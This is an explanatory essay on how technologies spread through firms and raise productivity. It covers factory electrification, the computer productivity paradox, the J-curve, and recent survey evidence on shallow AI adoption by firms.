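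Reluctance to scrap old steam engines cannot explain why factories bought new ones. Frankel's argument can explain some of these purchases, because a mill that expanded with its shafts and belts in place had good reason to buy another engine. The census totals don't show how many of the new engines went into old mills. The other likely reason is that electricity was still expensive or unavailable in many places. Even in 1909, factories generated most of the electricity they used. According to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, purchased electricity ran 36 percent of motor capacity in 1909, 57 percent in 1919 and 64 percent in 1929. Utilities had meanwhile adopted the steam turbine, which made large generating stations much cheaper to build and run, and had linked small local systems into regional networks.

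### Why serviceable plants lasted

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked well. Salter's rule shows why replacement could be unprofitable even with gains as large as Crocker's. If a reorganized plant makes 25 percent more with the same labor and other running inputs, its running cost per unit is 20 percent lower. A new building and machinery are worth buying only if their capital cost per unit is less than a fifth of the old plant's running cost per unit. The owner could install a motor in the old building for much less, but would then save mainly fuel.

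Devine reports that utilities had little success selling complete electric drive systems to manufacturers with their own generators, because few of these manufacturers would write off equipment early. Utilities did much better with firms that were building new factories, and with small firms that had been renting shaft power along with their floor space. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge, which removed part of the capital cost.

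Conditions changed in the 1920s, when power was cheap and investment was high, so more firms were building. Industrial wages were also 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, partly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Because new factories needed fewer workers, higher wages raised their cost by less than they raised the running cost of old factories. By Salter's rule, this brought forward the date for scrapping the old ones.

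### Cotton mills in North Carolina

The national totals can't show which factories switched or what they gained, and the individual census returns for the period no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) instead uses state reports on individual factories in North Carolina, including 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over that period, the share of mills using at least some electricity rose from 5 percent to 83 percent, with a 10–90 time of about 20 years.

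Several findings fit the theory of old equipment. Mills that used only steam were about 8 percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report than mills that used only water. Water power costs little to run once the wheel and dam are in place, so under Salter's rule it should stay in use longer. New mills adopted electricity sooner than the industry as a whole, and after 1915 the great majority opened with it. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 had no electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

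North Carolina's newer textile industry also moved ahead of New England's in electrification. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts mills. Frankel's argument predicts this difference, but the figures leave out mills that ran motors on electricity they generated themselves, which may have been more common in Massachusetts.

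Factories faced other obstacles besides old equipment. In industries other than textiles, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometers away. Corporations were also more likely to use it than individual owners, by about 9 percentage points within the same industry. Most of that difference disappeared once Damron accounted for each factory's capital. The cost may have stopped firms that could not raise money from electrifying, but firms planning large investments may also have chosen to incorporate.

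When a cotton mill electrified, its output per worker rose by about 10 percent relative to mills that did not. Its *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all the inputs measured, rose by 9 percent. These estimates are based on changes within the same mills over time, so they don't just reflect well-managed mills having been more productive all along. They could still be too high if managers made other improvements at the same time as they electrified.

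Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1 percent more, a difference that is not statistically significant. Because the comparison is between different mills, differences in management could explain part of the gap, but the result fits the view that adding motors to an old system achieves little. Damron found no increase in night shifts or cloth quality, and extra machinery and power explained little of the gain. Better organization of the work is therefore the most likely source, although the reports don't describe how the mills arranged their machines.

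### Did electricity cause the boom of the 1920s?

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David 1990) attributed the acceleration mainly to electrification. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factory drive in 1899 and reached half about two decades later, some forty years after the first central power stations. Productivity surged only then. David statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of secondary motors, a proxy for unit drive. He argued from this history for patience with computers, which had not yet visibly raised productivity.

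Electricity is a leading example of a *general-purpose technology*. By the criteria David and Wright quote, such a technology has wide scope for improvement, has many uses, is part of many products and processes, and strongly complements other technologies. Because of these complementarities, it becomes more valuable as people invent things to go with it, such as new factory layouts. It should raise productivity in most industries, and in the 1920s productivity growth did accelerate in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Capital per unit of output also fell in all but two of 17 groups, after rising in most of them for two decades, and the productivity of capital rose more where electrification had gone further.

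But several other changes affected most industries in the same years. Higher wages gave employers a reason to select and keep better workers. Moving assembly lines spread from Ford, and factories mechanized materials handling. David and Wright themselves describe the surge as a combination of electrification and a transformed labor market. According to Damron, studies that divide growth among its sources attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electricity.

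The North Carolina estimates suggest that even a quarter may be too high. American manufacturing productivity rose by 76 percent over the decade, while electricity's share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points. If each factory that switched gained 9 percent, as the cotton mills did, switching would have raised overall productivity by only about 2 percent. This calculation leaves out factories that already had motors and moved to unit drive, where much of the gain probably occurred. Other industries may also have gained more than cotton. Damron was able to follow some of their factories from 1915 to 1920, and output per worker rose by about 25 percent in those that electrified, with a wide margin of error. Even a gain of that size in every factory that switched would have raised overall productivity by only about 6 percent, so the case for electricity depends heavily on the reorganization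 of factories that the census had already counted as electric.

Britain offers a partial test, because its factories electrified under very different conditions. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every group of industries. David and Wright think this confirms that the effects of electrification were general. But growth accelerated by 1.3 percentage points in Britain, compared with 4.6 in the United States on a comparable measure. David and Wright attribute the difference partly to American high schools, which supplied workers who could easily learn new routines. If the same technology can have such different effects, much of the American surge must have depended on conditions that electricity did not create.

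Ristuccia and Solomou use the history of electricity to challenge the theory of general-purpose technologies, particularly its claim that such a technology lastingly raises productivity growth. The American figures give their doubts some support, since productivity growth in manufacturing fell back to about 2 percent a year between 1929 and 1937, although factories were still electrifying. But the Depression makes those years a poor test, and 2 percent was still well above the rate before the war. David and Wright worry instead that economists have applied the concept to too many inventions, from the waterwheel to the laser.

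Some countries electrified their factories without the long delay. Britain began building most of its national grid only in 1929, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan relied on steam for a much shorter time than America did. Both countries could adopt motors, generating stations and factory designs that American firms had spent decades developing. An American factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, when motors usually had less than one horsepower. Westinghouse did not sell the simpler and cheaper alternating-current motor until 1892, and the turbine became the main source of utilities' power only around 1917. Much of the forty-year lag was therefore spent inventing the system that factories eventually adopted.

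## Computers, reorganization and delayed productivity gains

David used the history of electric motors to argue for patience with computers. He was answering Solow (1987), who wrote in *We'd better watch out*, a book review for the *New York Times*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, American output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by 1.1 percent a year afterwards. Output per hour doubles in 24 years at the first rate and in 63 years at the second. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent a year. Meanwhile, information-processing equipment rose from 22 percent of business spending on equipment in 1977 to 34 percent in 1997.

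Computers probably did not cause the productivity slowdown that began in 1973, because they were still rare then. Griliches, who had moved from studying corn to studying productivity statistics, called the slowdown a problem but "not a computer problem". The puzzle is why so much new computing did so little to end it.

### Four answers

One answer is that firms had too few computers to affect growth much. Economists estimate an input's contribution to growth by multiplying its growth rate by its share of total costs. If computers make up 1 percent of costs and firms add 25 percent to their computing capital each year, computers add 0.25 percentage points to output growth. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found a contribution of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Even when Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, their estimate rose only to 0.3 or 0.4. Without such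 an adjustment, the method assumes that computers earn the same return as other capital, so it can't show whether firms used them well.

Another answer is that computers raised output but statisticians missed it. More than 70 percent of private computer investment went to trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services, where output is hard to measure. A cash machine, for example, handles a withdrawal for about half of what a teller costs, but customers make about twice as many withdrawals. The bank saves little, and the statistics leave out the customers' convenience. Triplett thinks such errors hide some productivity growth, but too little to explain the slowdown. They would also have had to grow after 1973, and they would probably have grown gradually, while productivity growth fell abruptly. Productivity also did badly in some computer-intensive factories, such as those making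 stone, clay and glass products, whose output is easier to count.

Computers may have been overrated. Triplett cites a newspaper report that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before completion. He also suspects that people who saw an unprecedented wave of innovation were counting new things rather than measuring growth rates. The average American grocery store carried 10,000 more products in 1994 than in 1972, but the number had only doubled, after quadrupling between 1948 and 1972.

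David argued that the productivity gains from computers were delayed. Triplett objects that the price of computing power fell by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, while electricity did not start to get cheaper until its fourth decade. Computers therefore replaced mechanical calculators quickly, and firms put them to their most valuable uses first. On this view, later uses should bring smaller gains. But a cheaper computer doesn't make it cheaper to retrain staff or redesign their work. If those are the main costs, a firm that buys computers early may still have to wait for the gains.

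### The surge and the second slowdown

Productivity growth then rose to 2.7 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, about double its average over the previous 25 years, according to *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000). Brynjolfsson and Hitt call this multifactor productivity, another name for total factor productivity, but the figure fits Triplett's series for output per hour much better. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) reports that estimates of computers' contribution to growth rose to 1.0 or 1.1 percentage points a year.

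The surge fits well with the argument that firms had too little computer capital, since computers contributed more once firms had more of them. It also fits the delay explanation, which had predicted it. It counts against the view that bad statistics were hiding most of the gains, because the surge appeared in the statistics even though services were still hard to measure.

Robert Gordon, a sceptic about computers, argued that productivity had soared in the industries that made them, with little sign of extra growth in those that used them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt answer that this split depends on the price index. If statisticians record a faster fall in computer prices, they count more output for the makers and more input for the users. This shifts measured productivity growth from users to makers, although the gain to the economy as a whole is the same.

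The surge did not last. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 percent in 2005–2021. A shortage of computers could no longer explain slow growth, and measurement errors could explain it only if they had worsened in many countries at about the same time.

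The delay explanation can account for the second slowdown. Reorganizing a firm raises the level of its productivity once, so growth should fall back when most firms have finished. But then decades of computing would have produced only about ten years of faster growth, which is also roughly what a moderate sceptic would say.

### Computers and reorganized work

Complementary investment is the spending on redesign, training, software and organization that a technology needs before it pays off. Two investments are *complements* if each raises the return on the other.

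Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a large maker of medical products, which they call MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machinery to offer more varied products. Management also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. But the workers kept their old habits. One explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products, which had been true of the old equipment. The new machines were flexible enough to run like the old ones, so the workers ran them that way, and unfinished goods piled up. The company eventually moved the machines to a new site with hand-picked young employees. The results were so good that management had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

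Any rival could have bought the same machines. A count of adopters would also have included MacroMed from the day it installed them, years before it benefited much from them.

*Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999) examines whether this pattern is general. Its survey of about 400 large firms found that those with more computing also gave more authority to individual workers and teams, and employed more skilled people. Firms in the top half for both computing and decentralization were on average 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

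The 5 percent figure doesn't establish that computing and decentralization are complements. If each independently raised productivity by 5 percent, firms with both would also be about 5 percent ahead of firms with one. Better evidence is that a given percentage increase in computing raised output by 13 percent more in decentralized firms than in the median firm. But good managers may both decentralize and choose better computer projects, and it is hard to tell from a survey how much of the gain comes from their skill and how much from the way they organize work.

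### Returns that rise over time

If reorganization takes years, the measured return to computers should be larger over longer periods. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this using data on about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They related growth in each firm's output, after allowing for its other inputs, to growth in its computing capital over periods of one to seven years.

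In one set of estimates, a 1 percent increase in computing capital raised output by 0.009 percent over one year and by 0.044 percent over seven. A firm that doubled its computing capital would therefore produce about 0.6 percent more in the short run and 3.1 percent more in the long run. Since computers made up about 1 percent of costs, the short-run gain roughly covers what the machines cost. The long-run gain is far larger, presumably because it includes the return on other investments the firm made in the meantime. The version published in 2003, which covers 527 firms, also finds contributions up to five times greater over five to seven years than in the short run.

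Measurement error could produce some of this rise. Yearly changes in a firm's computing capital are small and hard to measure, which pushes the estimated return towards zero. This problem fades over longer periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to remove such errors by using only the part of computer growth that they could predict from outside factors such as prices. The short-run returns were then higher, and in one version most of the increase happened within three years, so the delay may be shorter than seven years. Returns on research and development spending showed no similar rise, however, which suggests that not all investment in innovation follows this pattern.

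Between 1987 and 1994, investors valued a dollar of ordinary capital in large American firms at about a dollar, but each dollar of computing capital was associated with $5 to $20 of market value. Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer that for each dollar of computing capital, the typical firm had also built up $4 to $19 of assets that were not on its balance sheet, such as new procedures and trained staff. The association may also arise because firms with bright prospects bought more computers.

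### The productivity J-curve

These uncounted assets can distort productivity figures. When a firm pays its staff to redesign its work, the accounts record the wages as a cost but record no output, although the firm will use the new design for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the early years of a new general-purpose technology and overstate it later, so that measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

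Simple accounting shows how this works. Suppose a firm's staff and machines stay the same, so that any change in output counts as a change in productivity. Let Y be its counted output, U its yearly spending on uncounted assets, S the value of those assets at the start of the year, and r what each dollar of them earns in a year. Then

ΔY/Y = a + (rΔS − ΔU)/Y,

where Δ means the change from one year to the next and a is the growth due to genuine improvements in productivity. More spending on uncounted assets takes people away from producing counted output, and the assets add to it later.

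For example, a firm that produces $100 million of output a year spends four years diverting $5 million of effort a year to redesigning its work. The redesign earns 20 percent a year, and *a* is zero.

| Year | Redesign effort (U) | Redesign assets (S) | Counted output (Y) | Output including redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 96 | 101 |
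| 3 | 5 | 10 | 97 | 102 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 98 | 103 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 104 | 104 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent in year 1 and jumps by 6 percent in year 5. If statisticians counted the redesign as output, they would find neither change, and they would recognize the extra $4 million in year 5 as the return on a $20 million asset. The ordinary figures overstate productivity in year 5 because they include that return as a gain in efficiency.

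The formula also limits how much the J-curve can explain. Steady spending on uncounted assets lowers the level of measured output but not its growth, so measured growth is held down only while that spending keeps rising. In 1997, American purchases of computer hardware came to about 1.4 percent of GDP. At $4 of hidden investment per dollar of hardware, the low end of the stock market estimate, hidden investment would have been 5.6 percent of GDP. At $19 per dollar, it would have been 27 percent, which is hard to believe. If hidden investment had risen from nothing in 1973 to 5.6 percent of GDP in 1997, it would have cut measured growth by a little over 0.2 points a year. Total factor productivity growth had fallen by 1.7 points, so the J-curve could account for perhaps a seventh of the slowdown that Solow was talking about, and less once the assets began to raise output.

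It doesn't explain much of the second slowdown either. The 2018 version of the paper counts the hidden assets that go with research, software and computer hardware, and finds total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. But the gap in 2004 shows that they had understated growth before then too, and only an increase in the yearly error could help explain the slowdown.

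### Does AI follow a J-curve?

In 2018, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and co-authors, 2025) looked for a J-curve among American manufacturers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites that study for the idea that adopting AI can lower productivity before raising it, because a firm's management practices don't yet match its technology.

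Yu and colleagues studied 510 large listed American firms from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each firm's AI adoption from 1 (none) to 5 (deeply built into the business), based on what its annual reports said about AI. By 2025, 11 percent of firms had reached the top score. They compared each firm's results at different scores, allowing for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

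Outside the technology sector, profit margins followed a J-curve. They were 2.7 percentage points lower when a firm was piloting AI than when it had none, and 12.6 points higher when AI was deeply built in, though only 19 non-technology firms reached that stage. In comparisons within the same sector and year, the later gain remained, but the early dip was too small to distinguish from chance. The scoring may have contributed to the gain. A firm earned the top score of 5 only if AI was central to its "strategy and financial performance", so a firm that was already making good money from AI was more likely to get that score.

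Revenue per employee, the study's measure of productivity, followed only the first half of the J. Outside the technology sector, it was about 4 percent lower while firms explored or piloted AI, and about the same at the top score as with no AI. Technology firms showed no gain either. The higher margins could therefore have come from lower non-labor costs, from higher prices, or from successful firms being able to afford more AI.

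The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026), a summary of research that a technology company commissioned, shows how a large gain on one task can produce a much smaller overall gain without any J-curve. Software developers who use AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30 percent more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. If writing code is a third of the work behind a release, tripling its speed cuts the total work by two ninths, which allows about 29 percent more releases. That figure won't rise over time unless the other two thirds of the work also get faster.

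Productivity growth across the American economy picked up in 2024 and 2025. Some economists give AI part of the credit, but Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, consider its role unclear. The executives they surveyed reported larger gains from AI than their firms' revenue and employment implied. They also cite two very different forecasts. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by a total of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, reasoning from past technological revolutions, expect a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points every year.

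### What would count against delay

The delay explanation predicts that productivity gains will come later, so their absence today doesn't refute it. It has to be tested on its other predictions, such as heavy spending by firms on reorganization in the meantime. To mask one percentage point of growth a year for ten years, unmeasured investment would have to rise over the decade by an amount equal to at least 10 percent of output. A careful survey of how employees spend their time would detect that much retraining and redesign. If such a survey found only a small increase, the J-curve would be too small to explain the missing growth.

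The delay explanation also predicts which firms should gain, and roughly when. In *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), the investor Ming Lu cites a McKinsey survey in which 21 percent of firms using AI had redesigned their work from end to end. The 6 percent of organizations that got more than 5 percent of their operating profit from AI were three times as likely to have done so. That fits the explanation, although successful firms may just be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI. The 6 percent figure had not changed since 2025, but one year without growth is weak evidence against the explanation if the returns to computers took three to seven years to appear. Stronger evidence against it would be if firms that reorganized around AI in 2023 still produce no more per worker in 2030 than similar firms that didn't.

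Defenders of the theory might reply that the AI of 2030 is a different technology and that firms have had to reorganize again. This reply has some merit, since a procedure built around the mistakes of one model may be useless with the next. But if the delay starts over with every new model, waiting longer will never test the theory. Its defenders would then have to show that gains arrive sooner in work where the tools have changed least.

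## How deeply firms use a technology after adopting it

A firm that buys one computer-controlled lathe usually counts as an adopter, even if it still makes most of its parts on older lathes. *Intra-firm diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a firm's operations after the firm first uses it. Stoneman (2018), in *The diffusion of innovations*, calls it the "poor relation" of research on diffusion.

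Let A be the share of an industry's output that comes from firms using the technology at all, and D the share of those firms' own output that they produce with it. The technology's share of the industry's output is then

T = A × D.

If 80 of 100 equally large firms use the technology, each for a quarter of its output, then T, the technology's share of total output, is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20 percent. The old method still produces the other 80 percent, though someone counting only adopters would think diffusion was nearly over.

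Because D is an average over adopters, it can fall while every firm deepens its use. Suppose ten firms use a machine for half their output, and ten more of the same size then start using it for a tenth of theirs. D drops from 50 to 30 percent even though no firm has reduced its use.

### Diesel locomotives

It took about fifteen years for all the major American railroads to begin using diesel locomotives. Mansfield also measured how long individual railroads then took to replace their steam locomotives. He chose 30 large railroads at random and counted the years each took to go from 10 to 90 percent diesel locomotives.

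| Years from 10 to 90 percent diesel | Railroads |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | 6 |
| 5–7 | 3 |
| 8–10 | 11 |
| 11–13 | 7 |
| 14 or more | 3 |

The railroads took nine years on average to get from one tenth to nine tenths of the way through the switch to diesel locomotives. Seventy percent of them took at least eight years, and 10 percent took fourteen or more. The whole switch took longer, though Metcalfe describes these figures as the times railroads took to adopt the diesel fully.

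Counting locomotives understates diesels' share of the work, because one diesel could replace more than one steam engine. If each diesel replaced two, a railroad that replaced 50 of its 100 steam engines would own 25 diesels and 50 steam engines. Diesels would be a third of its locomotives but do half the work. When Mansfield used figures on freight service instead of ownership, the differences between railroads were smaller but still considerable.

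Mansfield's explanation applies the epidemic model inside a single firm. Each year a railroad replaces some fraction of its remaining steam power. He assumed that this fraction rises with the return on a diesel and falls with the risk that managers see in it. Managers see less risk as their own diesels perform well, so the fraction rises during the switch and diesel's share within the firm follows a logistic curve. Railroads that started late should switch faster because they already know more about how diesels perform. Railroads with plenty of cash should also switch faster, and so should small railroads, because they have less to buy and find it costly to run two kinds of locomotive side by side.

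All four coefficients had the expected sign, and together the four influences accounted for about 70 percent of the variation between railroads. But only two of the estimates are precise. The coefficient on how long a railroad had waited is six times its standard error, and the one on cash is nearly three times. The ratio is only 1.8 for the return on a diesel and 1.2 for size. Late starters may have had an advantage because they had learned from others, but they could also buy better diesels, because manufacturers kept raising the locomotives' power.

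### Delay between firms and delay within them

In *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, Battisti and Stoneman (2003) examined computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering, the technology Karshenas and Stoneman had studied. They showed that many years after the tools are first used, most firms may have them while the industry still makes only a small share of its output with them. They also projected the data backward and found that diffusion within firms tended to lag behind diffusion between firms throughout the diffusion process.

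With such a lag, the main source of delay changes over time. The growth rate of T is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of D. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, a share's growth rate is b times the fraction still to go. Suppose that A and D follow logistic curves with the same slope, and that A reaches 80 percent when D reaches 25 percent. At that point A is growing at 0.20b and D at 0.75b, so nearly four fifths of the growth in T comes from deeper use. When A was 10 percent, the two contributed about equally. A subsidy for first purchases alone would therefore have less and less effect on total use.

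Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman's *E-Business Usage Across and Within Firms in the UK* found a similar gap in how 8,173 firms used the internet in 2000. About 83 percent used it in some way, but only 26 percent bought or sold anything through it. The other users just had a basic online presence or looked up information. These figures measure how advanced firms' use was, which isn't quite the same as D, since a firm could sell online and still take nearly all its orders by telephone.

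### Why firms stop partway

Learning inside the firm, as in Mansfield's model, was long the standard explanation for how deeply firms use a technology. Stoneman and Battisti (1997), in *Intrafirm Diffusion of New Technologies*, collected new data on how much firms used technologies after adopting them and found little support for the standard model's predictions. Battisti and Stoneman (2005), in *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, proposed instead that a firm's depth of use depends on what further use is worth to it, and their data on machine tools were consistent with this.

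The probit model can also be applied to the individual tasks within a firm. In the version Battisti and colleagues use, a firm extends a technology until one more use would cost as much as it brings in. They expect each further use to bring in less than the last. If each brought in more, a firm would use the technology for everything or for nothing.

Uneven gains across tasks can produce wide but shallow adoption even if no firm is slow to learn. Suppose every firm has 20 tasks, and a new tool has a 10 percent chance of paying for itself in each, independently of the others. The tool then pays for itself in at least one task at 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, of firms. These firms adopt it, but on average they use it in only about 11 percent of their tasks, because one suitable task is enough for a firm to adopt the tool, even if it suits none of the others.

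Large firms look more eager to adopt a technology than they are because they have more tasks in which they might use it. If firms had a 10 percent chance of adopting a tool for each task, 41 percent of firms with five tasks would adopt it for at least one, and nearly all firms with 50 tasks would.

Old equipment can also slow firms that have already decided to switch. If a railroad's steam engines lasted 30 years and were evenly spread in age, the railroad would take 24 years to go from 10 to 90 percent diesel by replacing each engine only when it wore out. Railroads took nine years on average, which suggests that many scrapped engines that still ran. The age of a railroad's steam engines made a significant difference when Mansfield measured how much the railroad used its diesels, but not when he measured how many it owned.

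Resistance by staff is harder to measure. MacroMed's workers ran flexible new machines in the old way, so counting the machines would have overstated how deeply the firm used them. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Workers were more likely to use it if their employer encouraged them to. Differences in encouragement, workforce and industry together statistically accounted for nearly all of the gap between American and European use. Training did not predict use. But encouragement may not be the cause of greater use, because employers have more reason to encourage AI where it is more useful.

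### Many AI users, few hours

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the U.S. Census Bureau's 2026 supplement on AI, which covers November 2025 to January 2026. Eighteen percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting, and firms expected this to reach 22 percent within six months. The share was higher when weighted by employment, at 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted share was 50 to 60 percent.

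Most adopters (57 percent) used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census Bureau's list. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of adopters), strategy (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI mainly to write, analyze documents and search for information. Workers used AI in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function, so some workers evidently start before their firm does. In 65 percent of the firms where workers used AI, they used it for three or fewer tasks. Firms mostly used AI to help people with their tasks (66 percent) and rarely cut jobs because of it (2 percent).

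Firms that used AI more broadly performed better, although this may be because successful firms have more to spend on it. Use of AI in business functions was associated with falling employment, but workers' own use was not once the analysis controlled for use in business functions and investment in AI.

The share of working time is a more direct measure of depth. Bick and colleagues found that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026, but it took up only 5.2 percent of all work hours. Users therefore spent about 12 percent of their working time on it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) similarly shows that more than 40 percent of job tasks have at least a fifth of workers using AI for them, but fewer than 3 percent have at least half.

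Hours of use can understate how much work AI does, though. A programmer who spends five minutes instructing an AI agent and then leaves it to work alone for two hours would probably report five minutes of use. The gap will grow as people delegate more work this way.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time as the Census supplement. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, far more than in the Census data. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a parallel survey of American employees found an average of 1.8 hours. That is 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week, close to the estimate by Bick and colleagues.

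More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected sales per employee. This is unsurprising when use is so shallow. American workers' estimates of the time AI saves them add up to 2.3 percent of all work time. Even if firms turned all the saved time into extra sales, an executive could easily miss a gain of that size among normal changes in sales. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports another survey of American executives, also found adoption "widespread but shallow", although those executives did report productivity gains.

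### Why the adoption rates differ so much

The gap is widest for the United States, where the executive survey puts adoption at 78 percent.

| What the American figure counts | Source | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in at least one function | Bonney and colleagues | 18 |
| The same, weighted by employment | Bonney and colleagues | 32 |
| Firms using AI according to executives, weighted by employment | Yotzov and colleagues | 78 |
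| Workers using generative AI in their jobs | Bick and colleagues | 43 |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | Bick and colleagues | 5.2 |

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks the Census and executive surveys give different figures mainly because they cover different firms and weight them differently. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. These small firms are 90 percent of the Census sample and 38 percent of the executive sample. A Census figure mostly describes small firms, while the executives' figure mostly describes the firms where a typical worker is employed.

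Firm size can't explain most of the 60-point gap. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it by only 14 points, which leaves 46 unexplained. Even the very large firms in the sectors that use AI most, at 50 to 60 percent, are well below the executives' average for all firms.

The wording of the questions probably matters too. The Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples, while the European Union's statistical office lists specific technologies for firms to tick, which may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. Bick and colleagues project from the European results that about 34 percent of American firms would have counted as users in early 2025 under the European approach, twice the share the Census Bureau found that November.

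But in Germany the official survey also lists technologies, and it found 26 percent of firms using AI, against 65 percent in the executive survey. The executives are unlikely to have given higher figures because they were better informed, since the official survey is aimed at managers responsible for information technology. Differences in respondents' knowledge can't explain much of the American gap either. About 10 or 11 percent of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI, and even if all of those firms did, the Census figure would still be below 30 percent.

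The executives also answered questions about their own use of AI before those about their firm, so some may have counted a chatbot on their own laptop as use by the firm. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their firms use AI. Census respondents, by contrast, may think only substantial use counts, because for two years the Census Bureau had asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

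When firms use a technology in only a few tasks, the adoption rate depends heavily on how much use respondents think is worth reporting. In the example with 20 tasks, 88 percent of firms use the tool in at least one task, 32 percent in at least three and 13 percent in at least four. Two surveys of the same firms could therefore differ this widely even if every respondent answered honestly. If adopters typically used AI in most of their tasks, the threshold respondents chose would hardly matter.

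## Measured speeds of industrial processes and factory automation

The measured speed at which a technology spreads depends on what the historian counts and which starting date they choose. Automatic switching reached half of AT&T's American telephone network in about 1937. That was 48 years after an inventor built the first automatic switch, but 18 years after AT&T first installed one. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because a country can adopt a technology late, use it sparingly, or both.

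### Late arrival and light use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This lag ends roughly where a diffusion curve begins, so it isn't comparable with a 10–90 time, which measures the spread that follows.

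Records of a technology's first use in a country are rare, so economists infer the date from later quantities, such as electricity output. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, did this for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They assumed that a technology follows the same curve everywhere, apart from a shift to the right for late arrival and a shift down for less intensive use. In simplified form,

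ln y(t) = ln a + ln f(t − L),

where y is the country's use of the technology, f the common curve, L the lag and a the intensity of use.

The bend in the curve makes it possible to tell the two shifts apart. Use grows very fast just after a technology arrives and then slows down, so a country where it is still growing by 30 percent a year probably started recently. If use grew at a constant 7 percent a year, a country with half the leader's use could be ten years behind, or it could have started at the same time and use the technology half as much. But the method can go wrong if the curve's shape differs between countries. Where low wages keep growth slow from the start, for instance, the estimated arrival date may be too early.

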